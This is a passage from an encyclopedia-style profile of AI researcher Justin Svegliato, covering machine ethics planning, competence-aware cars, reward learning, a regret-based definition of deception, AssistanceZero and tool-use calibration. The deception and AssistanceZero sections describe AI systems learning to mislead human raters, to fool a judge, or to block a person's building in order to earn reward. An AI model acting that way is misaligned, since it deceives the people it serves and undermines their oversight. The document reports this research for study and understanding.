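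A further extension, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, covers partial observability, where the robot cannot be sure what state it is in. This uncertainty makes the moral principle harder to apply, as well as the task harder to do. For example, if a car's sensors cannot rule out heavy pedestrian traffic, a rule that allows no chance of a forbidden state would keep the car at low speed almost everywhere. Under a rule with some tolerance, the car could instead weigh each possible violation by its probability.

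### Later work on machine ethics

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, criticised the approach because it uses a single moral principle and may find no moral solution. Their planner considers several moral theories and always returns a policy. For each outcome of a policy, it checks whether an alternative would have avoided a moral violation and was foreseeably less likely to cause one. It then picks the policy least likely to lead to an outcome where such an alternative existed.

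In their example, Hal, a diabetic man, has lost his insulin and could steal some from a neighbour. If he waits for his next delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals, he always breaks a rule against theft, and one or both of them may die. When both welfare and the rule are considered, the probability of regret is 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so the planner favours waiting. A system that had to obey bans on both theft and risking death would find no acceptable policy.

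The first criticism is only partly right. The 2021 ethics statement allows for combining principles, but combining them makes it more likely that no policy will satisfy them all. On the second, Nashed and colleagues had already argued that having no solution can be useful because it gives developers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is appropriate. That argument works well before deployment, but it doesn't help a robot that is already in a dilemma. Kolker and colleagues also excluded policies that act at random because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, an objection that also applies to the car that speeds on a quarter of its trips.

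In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) also keep ethics separate from the task, but they do not cite or build on Svegliato's work. Their software monitors a robot as it runs and applies rules with explicit exceptions. One rule has a care robot show a patient the next exercise after a rest. If the patient has physical problems, the robot instead suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The software chose the correct response in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. Developers can change a rule without changing the robot's planner. However, the rules respond to the current situation, much as an ethical governor does, and do not compare whole policies.

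### Competence-aware systems

A developer who sets moral constraints knows in advance what to rule out, but often nobody knows in advance which situations a robot can handle. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea in a long article, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Basich is the first author of both and the corresponding author of the article. The other authors are Kyle Wray, Stefan Witwicki, Joydeep Biswas and Zilberstein. By the time of the article, Wray and Witwicki were at the Alliance Innovation Lab in Silicon Valley, where Nissan does research, and Biswas was at the University of Texas at Austin.

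A competence-aware system chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for it. The article's main example has four levels:

- no autonomy, where the human drives;
- verified autonomy, where the car asks for approval before a manoeuvre;
- supervised autonomy, where the car acts while the human watches, ready to take over;
- unsupervised autonomy, where the car needs no one to watch.

Competence here means the best level of autonomy to use in a given situation, taking into account the human help available, rather than how well the car drives. Some limits on autonomy are fixed, such as a law against self-driving in school zones. Others are tentative, and the system can relax them as it gains experience.

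The system learns from four signals: approval, disapproval, an override (when the human takes control) and no feedback. It uses them to estimate how the human will respond to each action at each level, and it includes these estimates in its plan. Under supervision, for example, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(no override) T(s, a, s′) + P(override) H(s, a, s′),

where T describes what happens if the car completes the action and H what happens if the human takes over. If the human rejects a request for approval, the car stays where it is.

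In an invented example, the car is trying to pass a parked truck that blocks its lane. Asking the driver takes 2 points of effort, supervising takes 1, a sudden takeover adds 10, and driving past the truck by hand takes 5. If the driver refuses a request, the car repeats it.

| Chance that the driver agrees with the car | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
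| 80% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The car should pass under supervision in the first case, ask in the second and hand over control in the third. At first it doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to learn the percentage from the driver's responses.

Trying a higher level of autonomy to learn can be dangerous, so the 2020 paper introduced gated exploration, a rule for trying new levels safely in the presence of a human authority. Basich and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about learning, the system eventually finds its true competence and uses the best level in every situation. They tested it in simulation on a campus delivery robot and a self-driving car. Across three experiments, the system quickly learned to operate at its competence in almost all situations, which reduced unnecessary reliance on people.

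The article adds a method for cases where the human reacts to something the system's model leaves out. If a driver overrides the car only in the rain and the model does not include rain, the overrides look random. The system then uses information it already has to divide its states more finely, without extra input from the human. Basich and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on a prototype self-driving car.

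This approach uses the human's judgment both to teach the car and to set the standard it is measured against. Basich and colleagues see this as an advantage because the car can respect a limit without understanding the reason for it. A driver may notice black ice that the sensors miss, for example. But a nervous driver who overrides safe manoeuvres will teach the car to ask for help it does not need, and an inattentive one may teach it too much confidence. The model also simplifies the human's role by accounting for the previous level of autonomy but not for how tired or frustrated a person becomes over a long drive.

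### The 2018 patent

Svegliato's home page also lists a patent on self-driving cars, *Introspective Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management* (Svegliato, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020), whose inventors are Svegliato, Witwicki, Wray and Zilberstein. The page dates it November 2018, which is when it was filed. The patent database entry *Justin Svegliato* shows that it was granted on 12 May 2020 and lists no other patents under his name. Nissan North America, the University of Massachusetts and the carmaker Renault own the patent.

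The patent covers the exception-recovery system from his metareasoning research. With this system, a car switches to a specialised handler when it meets a problem that its normal driving process does not account for.

The same three organisations own the patent *Introspective competence modeling for AV decision making* (2022), which they filed in October 2019. Its inventors are Basich, Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, and do not include Svegliato.

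## Berkeley and Microsoft, from November 2021

According to his home page, Svegliato spent 21 months as a postdoctoral fellow under Russell, became a research scientist at Berkeley in August 2023 and joined Microsoft in July 2024.

At Berkeley he worked in the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies how to build AI systems that serve human goals. Its faculty, according to its *Our People* page, include computer scientists and psychologists from Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Svegliato co-organised CHAI's workshop on AI safety in June 2023 and June 2024.

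In most of his Amherst research, a developer wrote down the robot's goal and the robot worked out how to pursue it. Much of the Berkeley research is about systems that have to learn the goal from people.

### Work continued from Amherst

Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), including both Russell and Zilberstein, continued the earlier line of research in *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs*, which applied metareasoning to the size of the planning model. A robot with billions of states can plan faster if it groups similar states, for example by ignoring which distant doors are open, but the resulting policy is less accurate. In 2021 Nashed and Svegliato had proposed a model that keeps full detail in some places and groups states elsewhere. The 2022 method uses deep reinforcement learning to choose where to keep the detail, and it does so while the robot is operating. Its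 inputs are quickly computed summaries of where the rewards lie and how the states connect. On one standard benchmark, the method beat several baselines and a strong hand-written rule.

Russell and Zilberstein also co-wrote a 2023 conference paper on robot architectures, which Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists as *Formal Composition of Robotic Systems as Contract Programs*, with Mason Nakamura as first author. A contract algorithm receives a fixed amount of time before it starts, and it may have no useful result if it is interrupted earlier. The paper treats a whole robot as a combination of such algorithms, so it returns to a problem from Zilberstein's dissertation, how to divide time between the parts of a system.

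In January 2023, Svegliato, Nashed and Su Lin Blodgett released a survey on fairness in sequential decision making. Fairness research often concerns single predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In a sequential problem, each decision also changes the circumstances of later decisions.

### Choosing which person to ask

Developers often train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues pointed out that this assumption persists even though annotators and researchers disagree 23% to 37% of the time.

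An earlier paper from the same group, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, asked which person a system should consult. It was a finalist for the best paper award at a workshop on AI safety. The method uses a standard model of human error, in which the probability that a teacher prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(i) − R(j)])),

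where R is the true reward of an item and β is the teacher's rationality. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and a teacher with a very high β almost never makes a mistake. The table gives the chance of choosing the better item when the two rewards are 1 point or 3 points apart.

| Teacher | 1 point apart | 3 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 95% |
| β = 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

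The teacher with β = 10 reveals which item is better but gives almost the same answers whether the gap is 1 point or 3. The teacher with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so its error rate shows how big the gap is. A less rational teacher is therefore sometimes more informative.

The system keeps a probability for every possible reward function. Before each question, it calculates which teacher's answer would, on average, make these probabilities most accurate, and asks that teacher. Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the reward depended on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. They used 21 simulated teachers, with rationality β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and ran the system 100 times with 100 questions per run. It learned the reward more accurately than systems that always asked the most rational teacher, always asked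 one with β = 1, or picked a teacher at random. It began with highly rational teachers to learn which restaurants were better, and later moved to less rational ones to learn how much better they were.

This result depends heavily on the model of error. A tired annotator who clicks at random one time in ten is as likely to err on large gaps as on small ones, so those mistakes contain no information about the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that the system knows every teacher's β and that all teachers share the same values. They listed both assumptions as subjects for future work.

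Freedman and colleagues added costs and a task to carry out at the same time. At each step, their system either acts or asks a teacher a question. If it acts, it sees what it gets but not how much that is worth. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a doctoral student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. With relevance scores of 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory, the first conference is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 and the second 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. If applications scored 6 instead, the values would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the program should recommend the second conference. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so the program has to learn how far apart their scores are.

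The method treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the relevance scores, and plans several steps ahead with a tree search. In 25 runs on each of 20 such tasks, it earned the most reward and learned the most accurate scores. The competing methods asked questions for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, as in ordinary RLHF. They also identified the best conference but earned less reward. A version of the new method that could choose when to ask but not whom typically failed to find the best conference.

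Freedman and colleagues tested the fixed schedules with questions to only the middle of three professors, whose β was 0.01. In the example above, this professor would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only about 52% of the time. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from the choice of professor rather than from the schedule.

They also applied the method to COVID-19 vaccine trials, with medical tests of different cost and accuracy serving as the teachers. It was the only method that both identified the best vaccine and reduced infections during the trial. A baseline that gave out vaccines at random earned slightly more reward on average because it spent nothing on tests, but it learned nothing about which vaccine worked.

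### A definition of deception

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), which Svegliato wrote with four others, measures deception by its effect on the listener. A system that learns from people's ratings may learn to raise them by misleading the raters, and training it not to do so requires a measure of deception. Checking whether its statements are true is not enough, because a true statement can leave a false impression and nobody can tell a listener everything.

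Their measure is the listener's regret, which is the reward the listener would have got by acting on prior beliefs minus the reward the listener gets after the conversation. The speaker counts as deceptive if regret is positive, meaning the conversation left the listener worse off, and as altruistic if it left the listener better off.

Suppose Sam is selling a house with three bedrooms and a leaking roof, and Luca had not planned to view it. Sam mentions only the bedrooms, and Luca wastes an afternoon on a viewing. Under this definition, Sam has deceived Luca without saying anything false. The reward can represent either the outcome of a task, such as how Luca spends the afternoon, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, so the definition yields two measures.

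To see whether the measures match ordinary judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive short interactions were, from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions from each of three situations: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between colleagues. The table shows each measure's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

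| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the effect on beliefs more closely than the effect on outcomes. The combined measure matched the ratings best, but it came from a regression, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4. It still matched them only loosely outside the house sale.

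The definition also leaves out intention, which many people consider essential to deception. The speaker in the model always knows the truth, but a real adviser who made a listener worse off through an honest mistake would count as deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues themselves raised a different problem, which is that a conversation may make someone's beliefs slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that matter for the decision. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in later work that did not include Svegliato, studied deception by language models in dialogue and measured it by the misalignment of beliefs.

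### Assistance games and AssistanceZero

Another approach is to remove the incentive to deceive. An assistance game is a model in which an AI helps a person whose goal it does not know and must infer. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016 under other names. Formally, the person and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward at each step,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ stands for the goal. Only the person knows θ. The assistant sees the state and everything both of them have done so far, and it tries to maximise their total expected reward. Misleading the person does not help, because the reward depends on the actual goal and not on the person's opinion of the result. The assistant also has a reason to find out more when it is unsure.

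Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Svegliato, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. A person has to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, using ten block types, including empty space. The assistant can move around and place or break blocks, but it cannot see the plan. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. The houses come from a collection people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some back for testing.

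Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It failed because an assistant that does not yet understand houses places most blocks wrongly, so it learned to do almost nothing. PPO did slightly better when they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added an extra reward for placing correct blocks. They warned that an assistant rewarded this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

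AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero has the rules of the game and can check who has won, but an assistant isn't given the goal or the person's next action, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts that action and the probability of each block type in every cell. If the network predicts an 80% chance of brick in a cell, placing a brick there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40% the value is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere.

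Training takes far more games than real people could play, so the assistant trained with simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people badly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, and combining imitation with planning brought the speed close to that of real people. The table gives results for two simulated builders, one using imitation alone and one combining it with planning.

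| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
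| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained assistant works like autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict what a builder will do next, and it acts when it is confident. The fine-tuned assistant received further training to imitate a human expert who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. Neither saved the builder more than about five actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search after training, so extra computing time during the game does not explain its lead.

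In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They were told nothing about their assistants. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others like them.

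The study supports the claim that assistance games can work on a large scale, but it does not show that they are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF assistant, because RLHF usually compares single responses, and a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. They used the fine-tuned assistant as a substitute, which had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate. The extension to chatbots is still a proposal, in which one language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the user's task. If the assistant could fool the judge, it would again have an incentive to deceive.

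### Confidence before using a tool

The news list on Svegliato's home page includes several papers on language models from September 2023 onward. He contributed to Tensor Trust and StrongREJECT, two datasets for testing how well these models resist misuse. In December 2023 a workshop accepted a paper he co-wrote on calibrating language models after RLHF. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

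*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) is also about calibration. It appeared at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, according to the online bibliography *Justin Svegliato*. Nishant Subramani did the work during an internship at Microsoft, which hosts the code. The paper deals with language models that use tools. A wrong call to a weather service does little harm, but a wrong call to a program that deletes files could erase a user's documents.

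Subramani and colleagues scored a correct call at 1 point, no call at 0 and a wrong call at −c. If the call is correct with probability p, making it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so the system should go ahead only if

p > c / (1 + c).

The system needs to be more than 90% sure when a wrong decision loses 9 points, but 10% is enough when it loses one ninth of a point. As in the stopping problem from Svegliato's doctoral research, a simple rule gives the right decision only if the estimate it uses is good.

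MICE estimates p using the language model's internal layers. The models tested process text through a series of 28 or 32 layers, and normally only the last one produces the output. MICE also reads a draft answer from each earlier layer and measures how similar it is to the final answer, because an answer that took shape gradually may be more reliable than one that changed sharply near the end. A separate, much simpler program, trained on 1,500 examples involving 50 tools, then combines these similarities with the probability the language model gives its answer.

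The table shows the average points per request for one of the three models, Llama3-8B-Instruct. The histogram method adjusts the model's own probability based on how often past calls with a similar probability were correct.

| Confidence estimate | Low risk (c = 1/9) | Medium risk (c = 1) | High risk (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Histogram method | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
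| MICE (best version) | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

At high risk, relying on the model's own probability leads to losses because that probability is far too high. The histogram method avoids these losses but scores zero, the same as a system that never uses a tool. MICE finds a few tool calls that are safe enough to make. Its advantage was statistically significant for all three models at medium risk and for two at high risk.

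The gains are still small in absolute terms. If the system made nearly every call at low risk, a score of 0.356 implies that about 42% of calls were correct. A perfect estimate would then earn about 0.42 points at every level of risk. MICE did no better than the simpler corrections on tools missing from its training examples. It also needs access to a model's internal layers, which developers of many leading models do not provide. Subramani and colleagues tested it on one artificially generated dataset and fairly small models.

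A competence-aware car that doubts its next move can ask the driver, but the system in these tests simply does nothing.

### Self-description and current post

In his biography on the center's staff page, Svegliato's goal is to build autonomous systems that operate for long periods "in an efficient, reliable, and ethical way". The biography mentions metareasoning and ethical theories such as utilitarianism, but not language models. On his later home page, his goal is to build "safe, intelligent agents" using planning, reinforcement learning and language models. The page lists AI assistants first, ahead of self-driving cars, humanoid robots and planetary rovers.

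The change matches his publications, though he kept working on the earlier subjects. In January 2024 a robotics conference accepted the paper on ethical compliance under partial observability. That June he announced he would co-organise a workshop on ethical robots, as he had in 2021.

The sources disagree about his current post. A copy of his home page stored in April 2026 lists him as a senior research scientist at both Microsoft and Berkeley, but also says he is looking for a full-time research position. Its newest dated entry is his move to Microsoft in July 2024, and the job search could date from before or after it.

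In September 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI still listed him as a research scientist. That is weak evidence that he held the position then, because the same page describes a psychologist's move to Princeton in July 2018 as upcoming. Recent papers are also inconclusive. *AssistanceZero* gives only a Berkeley affiliation for him in 2025, but a workshop had accepted a version of it in June 2024, before he joined Microsoft. A 2026 revision of the paper on teacher selection also has a Berkeley address for him, but that work dates from 2023.

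The Microsoft post is his latest position with a known date. It is unconfirmed whether he still held it at the end of 2026, or whether he kept a formal position at Berkeley while at Microsoft.
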